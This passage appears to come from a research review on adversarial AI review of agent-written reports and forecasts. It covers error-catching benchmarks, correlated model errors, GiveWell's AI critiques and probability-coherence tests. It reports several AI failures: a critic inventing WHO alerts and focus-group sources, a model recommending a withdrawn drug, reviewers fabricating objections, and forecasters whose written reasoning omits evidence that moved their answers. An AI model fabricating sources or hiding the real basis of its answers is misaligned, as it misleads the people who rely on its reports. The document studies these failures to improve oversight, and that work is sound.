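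*PRIME* (2026) describes an agent with a stricter form of separation. Before the agent records a finding, the same model judges whether the relevant condition is met, in a fresh context that contains only that condition and the source text. This context excludes the agent's answer and the quotation the agent relied on. The agent can record the finding only if the two answers agree.

The reviewer also needs the sources. With only the drone report, it could notice two conflicting dates, but not that the three-in-ten figure came from the law firm. EviGraph gives its reviewer the collected evidence and forbids it to use outside knowledge, which should prevent objections based on a faulty memory. But such a reviewer can't discover that a source is wrong or out of date.

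A reviewer with web access can discover this if it searches before it objects. When Zhu and colleagues had models judge whether web documents were genuine, they told the models not to reject a claim just because they didn't know it. Reviewers do sometimes make this mistake. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) examined 1,995 false alarms by reviewers from other developers in a later experiment on the same 30 texts. By a rough keyword count, 136 of them dismissed a feature or tool as non-existent because the reviewer didn't know it. A research agent that reports recent news could easily provoke the same objection.

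### Which model, and how many rounds

A different model may catch errors that the first one misses. In the same experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4%, and the mixed pair's lead over them was small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

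Which reviewer scored highest also depended on the type of text. On the tutorials, which are closest to a research report, reviews by outside models scored 30% to 42%, while Claude's scored 17% to 25%. On code, Claude's fresh-session review scored highest. These comparisons are rough because the program that matched findings to planted errors could credit a finding just for naming the right line. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) also recommends reviewers from another developer, but notes that they still share some errors with the model that wrote the text.

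Extra rounds of review find a few more errors but raise many more false alarms. In Song (2026), *More Rounds, More Noise*, the reviewer asked questions about the text, received answers from a separate session and reviewed the text again. The second round raised the average number of planted errors found from 2.64 to 3.03 per text, and the number of false alarms from 5.23 to 8.47. F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. The single review scores higher here than in the table above because the matching program accepted looser matches. Song suggests that once a reviewer has found the obvious errors, asking it for more leads it to invent some.

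Part of the fall comes from the scoring, which penalises a reviewer for describing the same error twice. Without this penalty, the F1 calculated from the averages would be about 0.41 for one round and 0.37 for two. Some false alarms may also be genuine faults that nobody planted. If the evidence step filters out the remaining false alarms, the main drawback of a second round is the extra time, but if the agent acts on every objection, the second round can make the draft worse.

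### Gains in medicine and software

#### Banned drugs

For *Trust but Verify* (2026), Osama, Amjad and colleagues wrote 103 multiple-choice questions whose textbook answer is a drug that regulators have since withdrawn, banned or given a severe warning. In their system, one model plays every role. A clinical agent picks a treatment, a second agent extracts the names of the drug and the illness, and an auditor searches the web for bans and warnings. If the auditor finds one, the clinical agent has to choose again, up to three times, or decline to recommend anything.

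Five open models gave unsafe recommendations on 90% to 99% of the questions when they answered alone, and on 36% to 41% with the full system. In the paper's results table, the average error rate fell from 96% to 38%, a drop of 58 percentage points, or 61% in relative terms. The paper describes the reduction as about 53%, but only the model that improved least had a drop of 53 points.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the adversarial step, because the auditor could search the web and the models answering alone could not. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of data agents, uses a better control, a second ordinary run with the same tools and no instruction to check anything. Search alone isn't always enough, though. In one of Osama and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT-5.3 found that a drug had been withdrawn and recommended it anyway.

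Since the expected answer to every question was an unsafe drug, a system that refused to answer anything would have had an error rate of zero. The test therefore can't show how often the auditor would block a safe drug. Between 14% and 26% of calls to the system's agents failed, which may account for some of the remaining errors.

#### Code and false consensus

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, added a critic whose job is to challenge the reviewer. The main agent writes code, and the reviewer and critic discuss the review for up to five rounds without changing the code. The main agent then edits it and the process starts again, until the reviewer and critic agree at once that there are no flaws. Qiu and Gill compared this with simpler methods on 105 programming problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout:

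| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No review | 77% |
| Agent reviews its own code | 77% |
| One separate reviewer | 77% |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% |
| Three reviewers and an agent that combines their reviews | 82% |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% |

Adding one or two reviewers made no real difference. Qiu and Gill attribute the gain in the last row to the interaction between reviewer and critic, but this method also let the main agent edit its code repeatedly, while the methods with one or two reviewers allowed only one edit. Its lead over the next-best method is about five problems.

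The same method did worse than a single reviewer when the task was to write the review itself. An LLM judge compared the comments on 100 real code changes with those of human reviewers. The reviewer and critic together had an F1 of 0.457, against 0.495 for the single reviewer. Two cases show how they reached a false consensus. In one, the critic accepted all the reviewer's vague doubts and added another, and the judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In the other, the critic noticed a real bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in.

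Qiu and Gill then changed only the prompts. The critic now had to agree, cite code that contradicted the reviewer, or raise a concern without such code. If the critic raised a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted it. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. Because Qiu and Gill wrote the new prompts after studying failures on the same 100 changes, the gain may be smaller on other changes.

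#### Reviewers told to disprove

In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in widely used software and had other agents try to disprove each suspected flaw. In the first stage, one agent argues that the flaw is real and two try to refute it. The two opponents see only the claim, so the first agent's reasoning can't influence them. Claims that survive go to a larger panel, then to a practical test such as running the code, and finally to a critic from another model family.

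The process rejected about 79% of some 171 suspected flaws. Agarwal did not check how many of the rejected flaws were real, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy. At least one was real, a flaw in an image-colour library that the reviewers unanimously dismissed because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. An agent with different instructions later found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number.

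The opposite also happened when ten reviewers, one of them a stronger model, unanimously confirmed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that did not exist. A fresh agent disproved it by compiling the software and running three test cases. Agarwal then made practical tests mandatory. Agarwal did not run the process with individual stages removed, so each stage's contribution is unknown. Opening the source is the nearest equivalent to a practical test for a cited claim. A forecast can't be tested this way until the outcome is known.

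### Research reports and forecasts

The most direct evidence that review removes errors from research reports comes from Zhu and colleagues' experiment with planted documents. Having a second agent check each claim made false conclusions less common but did not eliminate them.

Revision can also damage a report. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five deep research agents feedback on their reports. The feedback was a request to add a missing point, a request to change the format, or just an instruction to reflect on the report and revise it. When asked to add a missing point, the agents did so more than 90% of the time. But averaged over the three kinds of feedback, their revisions lost or weakened 16% to 28% of the points in their first reports, depending on the agent.

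Citations had problems too. The table shows the share of cited claims that their sources supported, averaged over three sets of questions, for the four agents that give citations.

| Agent | First report | After "reflect and revise" | After a request for a missing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 69% | 63% | 55% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 74% | 13% | 55% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 76% | 71% | 70% |
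| DR Tulu | 69% | 65% | 64% |

Better prompts and a separate agent for revisions did not solve the problem. The feedback came from simulated users and a fixed instruction, not from an adversarial reviewer with evidence, so the results apply mainly to the revision step. They suggest that an agent should change only the sentences a reviewer objects to, and that someone should then recheck the whole report.

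Reviewers also seem better at improving details than at questioning the overall approach. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a critic raised 21 to 26 points in each run of an autonomous research agent, and the agent adopted most of them. They changed how the agent compared or measured things in every run, but never changed its research question.

People may be most useful for settling disputes. In *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark of claims from deep research reports, experts audited disputed verdicts and reached 90.9% accuracy after four rounds. They were much less reliable when they labelled claims once, without these audits.

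A reviewer can check a forecast's inputs more easily than its final number. It could notice that the drone agent had counted a press announcement as publication in the gazette, but it could not look up whether 30% is right. Self-review may not help here either, since the models in Schoenegger and colleagues' study forecast worse when told to evaluate several of their own forecasts and select one. The models had no new evidence, however, so the result is weak evidence about an independent reviewer.

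### GiveWell's test on its own research

Between May and September 2025, GiveWell used AI to criticise its research in six areas of grantmaking. It gave the AI its published report, internal material such as grant documents, and a literature overview from a deep research tool. It prompted the AI to produce 20 to 30 possible critiques, check that each was not already in the report, estimate its effect on cost-effectiveness and select the best 15. Staff then decided which were worth pursuing. Each area took about 75 minutes of staff time, including an hour to review the output.

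| Area | Critiques | Worth pursuing | Of these, new to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis in pregnancy | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria drugs | three sets | 3 | 0 |
| Bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

GiveWell estimates that about 15% of the critiques are useful. In the five areas where the total number of critiques was reported, staff wanted to pursue 14 of roughly 85, and six of these were new to GiveWell. One new critique was that malnourished children enter treatment when their weight is lowest, so some would gain weight anyway, making the programme look more effective than it is. The critiques that GiveWell already knew about are also informative, because they were not in the material the critic was given. Some matched concerns about the seasonal malaria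 programme that a human team had taken several weeks to identify.

Most of the other critiques were unlikely to change GiveWell's conclusions or were based on misunderstandings of its work, such as objections to data it doesn't use. The critic also gave baseless figures, such as a 15% to 25% fall in cost-effectiveness, and apparently made up procurement alerts from the World Health Organization. It claimed that free chlorine dispensers might discourage officials from investing in piped water, citing focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that GiveWell could not find. GiveWell still considered the concern plausible and planned to investigate it. ReviewGrounder's rule would have kept this objection as a question, but a rule that deleted every objection with a false source would have removed it.

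When GiveWell discussed the test on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that a critique about cloudy water was slow to check because it gave no sources. GiveWell replied that asking for many citations at the start had produced worse critiques, so staff asked for sources only when a critique looked credible. The commenter also asked whether researchers could have found more by spending the same time on the literature. GiveWell had not tested this rigorously, but thought the AI was worth using in areas GiveWell had studied less, but not in well-studied ones such as bed nets. It guessed that the share of critiques that were useful had since risen to about 30% with newer models.

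Human review has had much larger effects at GiveWell than AI review, though no one has compared the two on the same task. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, a human review of its four top charities in 2023 found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. GiveWell estimates that the review led to about $37 million in grants it would not otherwise have made and prevented about $20 million in others. It does not expect the AI critiques to lead to major changes in its grants.

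An outside developer argued in *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem* that the limitations came from giving one prompt too much to do. They split the work on water chlorination among several agents, including one that checked every citation, one that ran GiveWell's spreadsheet and two that challenged the critiques. Of 31 critiques, 28 survived, and the developer reported no hallucinations.

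This 90% survival rate isn't comparable with GiveWell's 15%, which reflects the judgement of its staff. The developer acknowledged that the filters might be too lax, and the adversarial stage rejected only two of the 30 critiques that reached it. Commenters asked whether GiveWell's published findings had leaked into the analysis, and whether the improvement came from using Claude instead of GPT. GiveWell replied that it had since built its own multi-agent system, in which most agents were critics with different roles, and that this system worked better than the original process.

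## Why errors survive adversarial review

Suppose a research report makes 100 claims and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and the agent fixes those 12, so 8 remain. The reviewer also objects to 8 of the 80 correct claims, and the agent "corrects" 2 of these into errors. The revised report has 10 errors, half as many as the draft. In general:

errors left = W × (1 − d) + C × f × h

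Suppose an agent makes W wrong claims and C correct ones. A reviewer catches a share d of the wrong claims and objects to a share f of the correct ones, and a share h of these mistaken objections lead the agent to introduce an error. If the agent corrects every error the reviewer catches, the number of errors after review is W(1 − d) + Cfh. With W = 20, C = 80, d = 0.6, f = 0.1 and h = 0.25, that is 20 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 10.

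A second reviewer that also catches 60% of errors would leave about 3 of the 8 that the first one missed, if its misses are independent of the first reviewer's. If the two share blind spots and the second catches only 20% of the 8, about 6 remain.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. For two reviewers that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, the share that both miss is

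p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With 20 errors and two reviewers that each miss 40%, it gives:

| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16% | 3.2 |
| 0.26 | 22% | 4.4 |
| 0.36 | 25% | 4.9 |
| 0.67 | 32% | 6.4 |
| 1 (identical) | 40% | 8.0 |

The fourth row is the case of shared blind spots described above. On a simpler task, Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. If these correlations hold for reviewers of research reports, a second reviewer would leave between four and five of the 20 errors.

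### How many errors a reviewer catches

Measuring what share of errors a reviewer catches requires knowing where the errors are, so *Time to REFLECT* (2026) used planted ones. A language model altered one step or passage in the record of a real agent's work, for example by changing a citation so that the source no longer supported the claim. Two people with graduate-level expertise confirmed that the altered version contained the fault and the original did not. LLM judges then scored the two versions separately, and a judge succeeded if it gave the original the higher score.

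The resulting benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 such pairs. The table shows how often five of the 14 judges succeeded, including the best in each column.

| Judge | Faults in reasoning | Faults in tool use | Faults in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (open weights) | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
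| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

No judge reached 55% in any column. Ties count as failures, so these low rates don't mean that the judges usually preferred the faulty version. A judge that rates a long report from 1 to 5 on a few qualities may well give the same marks after one citation changes. One model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning faults, which suggests that it gave most pairs equal scores. REFLECT therefore shows that overall scores are insensitive to single faults. A reviewer told to list errors might find more.

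Judges did better when they scored one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning faults and from 38.0% to 55.3% on report faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose to 55.4% on reasoning faults and 56.9% on report faults. Scoring the whole text worked better for faults that depend on context, such as drifting from the user's question. A reviewer that checks claims one by one therefore also needs to read the report as a whole.

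*DeepFact* tested checkers on a task closer to the one in the formula: deciding whether each claim in a research report is supported. The paper's own checking agent searches for documents and then asks detailed questions about each one. Judging from its published precision and recall, when running on GPT-4.1 it caught roughly three quarters of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about 12% of the supported ones. GPT Researcher, a general research agent adapted into a checker, rejected only about 1% of the supported claims but caught less than a third of the unsupported ones. It tended to accept a claim when the sources were merely on the same topic. The comparison may be biased towards the paper's own agent, because that agent's objections had helped to correct the benchmark's answers.

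No comparable figure exists for h, the share of mistaken objections that create new errors, so the 25% in the example is a guess. The nearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who had agents revise their reports. When asked to add one missing point, the agents dropped or weakened between 24% and 39% of the points already covered, though losing a point is different from making a false claim.

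### Specialists miss errors too

*DeepFact* also tested people with PhD-level expertise. Research agents answered questions that these specialists had proposed in their own fields, and each specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. For most of these, the researchers had inserted a realistic error into a sentence from a report, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The others were narrow, cited claims that the researchers had confirmed.

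Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 test claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims contained planted errors. Only 23 claims were true, so at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes were on claims with planted errors.

The specialists then audited the verdicts of three agents in turn. When an agent disagreed with the current answer, it had to present evidence, and the specialist decided whether to change the answer. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. Each audit used a stronger agent than the last, so the design doesn't show how much of the gain came from better evidence and how much from checking again.

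The published percentages for the first audit correspond to these numbers of claims:

| Specialist alone | Agent | Claims | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The audit worked well when the agent was right and the specialist was wrong, and it misled the specialist on only four claims. But it corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong. The specialists rechecked a claim only when the agent disagreed with them, so they didn't recheck the errors they shared with it.

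The same weakness affects some evaluations of checkers. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with evidence, the *DeepFact* checker matched the existing labels on 84.6% of claims. After examining the disagreements, the researchers raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7%. Reviewing only the disagreements cannot lower the estimate, because any claim that the checker and the label both get wrong still counts as correct.

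When people and automated reviewers disagree, it is often unclear which is right. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a five-country study of AI-written medical notes. Clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes, and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the reviewer may have raised many false alarms.

### Mistakes that models share

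Models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models.

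More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and design. Replacing a weak reviewer with a strong one therefore reduces the number of misses but may make the remaining ones more alike. The researchers also used some models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. The models used as judges overrated those less accurate than themselves, because they counted a wrong answer as correct whenever they had given the same one.

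Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task that resembles checking a claim against a source. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority verdict of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

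effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1 / 0.391). The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as errors are defensible readings. A panel checking plain dates and figures would probably do better.

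Choosing reviewers from different model families does little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models assess true and false statements, and used a small classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest depends on how often each model is wrong.

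The second reviewer's accuracy therefore matters more than its model family. In the example with 20 errors, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the number of missed errors by about half an error. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second reviewer that catches 80% of errors instead of 60% reduces it by almost two.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two different kinds of judge, and each vendor's higher-tier model had the same problem. The models in all these studies worked separately, but reviewers that discuss a draft can also talk each other into a false consensus, as Qiu and Gill's reviewers did.

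Voting, or any other way of choosing among models' answers, cannot correct an error when none of the answers is right. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same open-ended mathematics problems, and 5.2% of the problems were solved by none of them. That is 17 problems, and a few could reflect mistakes in the answer key. A reviewer that opens a new source or runs a calculation can still find an answer that none of the models gave.

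### Reasons that the written reasoning leaves out

A reviewer can check the written rationale that usually accompanies a forecast sentence by sentence, but the rationale may not mention the evidence that affected the probability. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small model trained for forecasting. They gave it news articles with each question, then removed one article at a time and compared the new forecasts and reasoning with the old. Of 1,303 removals, 460 changed the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt.

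Suppose the drone agent forecasts 30% with the trade newspaper's article and 22% without it, but its rationale discusses only the ministry's timetable both times. A reviewer could confirm every sentence about the timetable without learning that the article had added eight percentage points. The reviewer would have to rerun the forecast without the article to discover this.

The 23% is a rough figure. Sarfati and colleagues averaged only three runs per prompt, so some of the shifts may be sampling noise. They measured changes in the reasoning by word and character overlap, which could miss a small but decisive change, such as a different figure in one sentence.

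The model disclosed its use of misleading evidence much more often. When the researchers added an invented article to each of 489 questions, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it in 81.2% of cases, and adopted it without mention in only 2.5%. A reviewer that checks sources would have a good chance of catching the false evidence when it is cited. The difference may arise because an article written to mislead stands out, while a real article is often one of several that support the same conclusion.

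In a larger model from the same family, much of the forecast was settled before the reasoning began. When it had to answer without reasoning, the model gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, with nearly the same confidence. Reasoning before answering raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points. Objections to the rationale may therefore improve the written explanation without changing the forecast. However, these models received their articles in the prompt. A research agent that reasons about what to search for next may depend more on its reasoning.

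### Omissions and leaning probabilities

Review works better on wrong statements than on omissions, because a reviewer can compare a statement with its source. If the drone report gives 31 March as the consultation's closing date, for example, a reviewer can quote the notice, which gives 31 January.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) measured the difference with 240 lists of acceptable answers to word-meaning questions. The researchers either added two wrong entries to a list or removed two correct ones, then asked models to repair it. They also gave the models the correct lists and counted the unnecessary changes.

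| Model | Wrong entries caught | Missing entries restored | Needless additions per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model restored more of the missing entries, partly by proposing many additions of every kind. These are old models and the lists are artificial, so the exact rates won't carry over to research reports, but the explanation probably will. A reviewer can object to an entry just by judging it, but to notice a gap, it has to think of the missing item itself.

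Source documents can help a reviewer spot what a report leaves out. If the drone report omits the ministry's record of late publication, a reviewer that sees only the report is unlikely to ask about it, but one that also has the law firm's note could find it there. The reviewer may still miss the omission. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and a shortened copy and asked what was missing, and they did poorly, although a simple program can solve the task. If the agent never found the law firm's note, the reviewer would have to search for it.

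A uniform bias in the probabilities is even harder to catch. Suppose an agent's forecasts are all eight percentage points too high, so it gives the drone limit a 38% chance when the evidence supports 30%. No page contains the right number, so the rule that every objection needs a quotation would filter out a correct objection to the 38% along with the mistaken ones.

A reviewer may also share the agent's bias. In Kohli's panel, overuse of "contradiction" accounted for 51% of the wrong verdicts on items that all nine judges got wrong, although "contradiction" was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items. Models' forecasting errors are also correlated, so a second model may judge 38% to be about right. The bias is visible only across many forecasts, and a reviewer normally sees one at a time.

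### Where judges and people agree

*DeepFact* reports more encouraging results when agents took over the specialists' role. Each agent audited another's verdicts by choosing between them and its own. In every pairing, the resulting verdicts were more accurate than the other agent's original ones. It made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker agent did the auditing, which suggests that the evidence the two had gathered mattered more than skill in weighing it.

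*A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement between judges and people than REFLECT would suggest. An LLM judge scored ten research reports on 254 criteria covering comprehensiveness, insight, adherence to instructions and readability. Five people with research experience read the reports, the scores and the judge's reasons, and marked each score as reasonable or unreasonable. They marked 97.5% of the scores as reasonable, and all five did so on 88.6% of the criteria.

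The two studies tested the judges differently. In REFLECT, a judge had to react to a single altered step or passage, and the researchers knew which version was faulty. Shi and colleagues' annotators had to decide whether a judge's score was defensible, and more than one score may be defensible for a quality such as depth. The annotators also saw the judge's score and reasons before giving an opinion, which makes agreement more likely than if they had scored the reports themselves. A judge can give a report a sensible score for depth and still overlook a citation to the wrong source. Including some deliberately wrong scores would show how readily the annotators object.

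## Detecting biased probabilities before the outcomes are known

An agent whose probabilities are all eight points too high can pass a review, but asking it a related question can sometimes expose the problem. Suppose it gives the drone limit a 38% chance of adoption by 30 June and, in a separate session, a 78% chance of no adoption by then. The two answers total 116%, so at least one of them is wrong. This is a coherence test, which checks whether related probabilities obey the rules of probability. It doesn't require knowing the outcome, so an evaluator can run it today on a question that resolves in 2050.

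### Rules that related probabilities must obey

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) contains an early set of such tests, covering four rules for forecasts. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the set to ten rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. The table shows five of the most useful rules, each with invented answers that break it.

| Rule | Formula | Answers that break it |
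|---|---|---|
| An event and its complement sum to 1 | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Adopted by 30 June: 38%. Not adopted by then: 78%. |
| A conjunction is no likelier than its parts | P(A and B) ≤ P(A) | Adopted: 30%. Adopted with fines: 35%. |
| A later deadline is no less likely | P(by June) ≤ P(by December) | By June: 30%. By December: 25%. |
| Conditional probabilities multiply | P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B) | Minister stays: 80%. Adopted if the minister stays: 35%. Both: 40% (should be 28%). |
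| Scenarios average out | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | Firms sue: 50%. Adopted if they sue: 10%. Adopted if not: 40%. Adopted: 35% (should be 25%). |

The second and third rules are cases of a more general rule that if A guarantees B, A can't be more likely than B. This also applies to thresholds, so a film can't be more likely to get a 95% rating than a rating of at least 90%.

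A failed test shows that the answers conflict but not which one is wrong. The evaluator also has to make sure that the questions are related in the way the rule assumes. If the agent takes "not adopted" to mean "formally rejected", its two answers leave out the case where the ministry misses the date, and they don't have to add up to 100%. Each question needs its own session, because the model can adjust its second answer to fit the first if the first answer is in its context.

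#### Does new evidence move the estimate the right way?

If the agent learns that the ministry published two, four, six or eight of its last ten rules on time, its estimate should rise at each step. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) ran a test of this kind on five models and also checked whether they followed the conjunction rule. In English, the models broke the conjunction rule in 0% to 10% of cases, but their estimates moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of the comparisons between weaker and stronger evidence. The evidence test is less strict than the others because it assumes that the question writer ranked the evidence correctly, and the rules of probability don't determine that ranking.

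When the strength of the evidence is known, Bayes' rule gives the exact amount by which a probability should change. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally broke this rule when they updated their probabilities, but came much closer to following it when they used reasoning and could run code.

Another test follows a single estimate through a research run. If the agent already expects its next search to raise the 30%, it should raise the figure now. Its next change should therefore be unpredictable from its current estimate. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tests this by fitting a line:

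next change = β₁ × current estimate + β₀ + random error

The slope β₁ should be zero. A positive slope means that high estimates tend to keep rising, as if the agent were becoming more committed to its view, and a negative slope means that it overreacts and then corrects itself. Sampling noise can look like overreaction, because an estimate that is high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one, so the slope needs a correction for noise.

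### Measuring a violation as a guaranteed betting profit

Researchers need a common scale to compare violations of different rules, and they usually get one by treating probabilities as prices. Filbry and colleagues give the example of an agent that assigns 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative. If the agent regards these as fair prices, it will pay $0.60 for a contract that pays $1 if the first outcome happens, and $0.50 for the matching contract on the second. A bettor who sells it both contracts receives $1.10 and pays out $1 whichever outcome happens.

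A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is a Dutch book. According to a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this to score whole groups of forecasts. They calculate the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked:

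profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses the stakes that give the best result in the worst outcome. For the 60% and 50% above, the bettor stakes half a dollar against each event and makes five cents. The five cents also measures how far the answers are from coherence. Changing them to 55% and 45% would make them coherent, and any other fix would also move at least one answer by five points or more.

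In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B forecast a share's return on the next trading day. It gave a 40.00% chance to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to either, although the first two figures add up to 78.33%. Suppose bets that pay a third of a dollar were priced at these probabilities. A bettor who bought one on the small fall and one on the small rise, and sold one on either happening, would make about 1.1 cents whatever the share did.

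Paleka and colleagues use a different betting market, in which prices shift as the bettor trades. For an event with stated probability p and a complement with stated probability q, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

Answers of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Answers of 50% and 51% give only 0.0001, so tiny discrepancies hardly count. The profit is also larger for errors near 0 and 1. Answers of 89% and 1% add up to ten points less than 100%, but they give a profit of about 0.057, almost six times that for 50% and 60%. This makes sense for rare events, where the difference between 1% and 11% can change a decision.

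### How often models break the rules

Paleka and colleagues took questions from prediction markets and news articles, used a model to generate logically related versions, and asked the forecaster each version separately. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed when judged by the profit threshold.

| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Event and complement | 58% | 52% |
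| Event that guarantees another | 27% | 18% |
| Conjunction and its parts | 24% | 23% |
| Conditional probabilities | 41% | 66% |
| Average over scenarios | 47% | 45% |

The second and third checks have the lowest failure rates partly because they only set limits. An agent that answers carelessly for June and December has a good chance of giving December the higher probability by luck, but little chance of giving two complementary events probabilities that sum to exactly 100%.

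Newer models do better on simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on prediction-market questions and reports that most handled nested and mutually exclusive events correctly. Potash's *Latent Coherence* (2026) found that seven recent models' probabilities for a complete set of alternatives nearly always summed to about 100%.

Potash's main test was harder. In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. One of them, the Gazette, reports that it won't, but the Gazette may be careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from its record. On the evidence given, the exact probabilities are 25.8% that the Gazette is careful, 11.4% that the plant closes if so, and 37.4% that it closes if not. The overall chance of closure must therefore be

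0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call and compared the model's direct answer with the probability its other answers implied. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Other models were less consistent. Potash also asked some items in three wordings. GLM 5.3's gaps mostly scattered around zero, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's were often all positive or all negative for an item, so averaging over wordings would help GLM more than Gemini. Even the persistent gaps differed from item to item, so subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't remove them.

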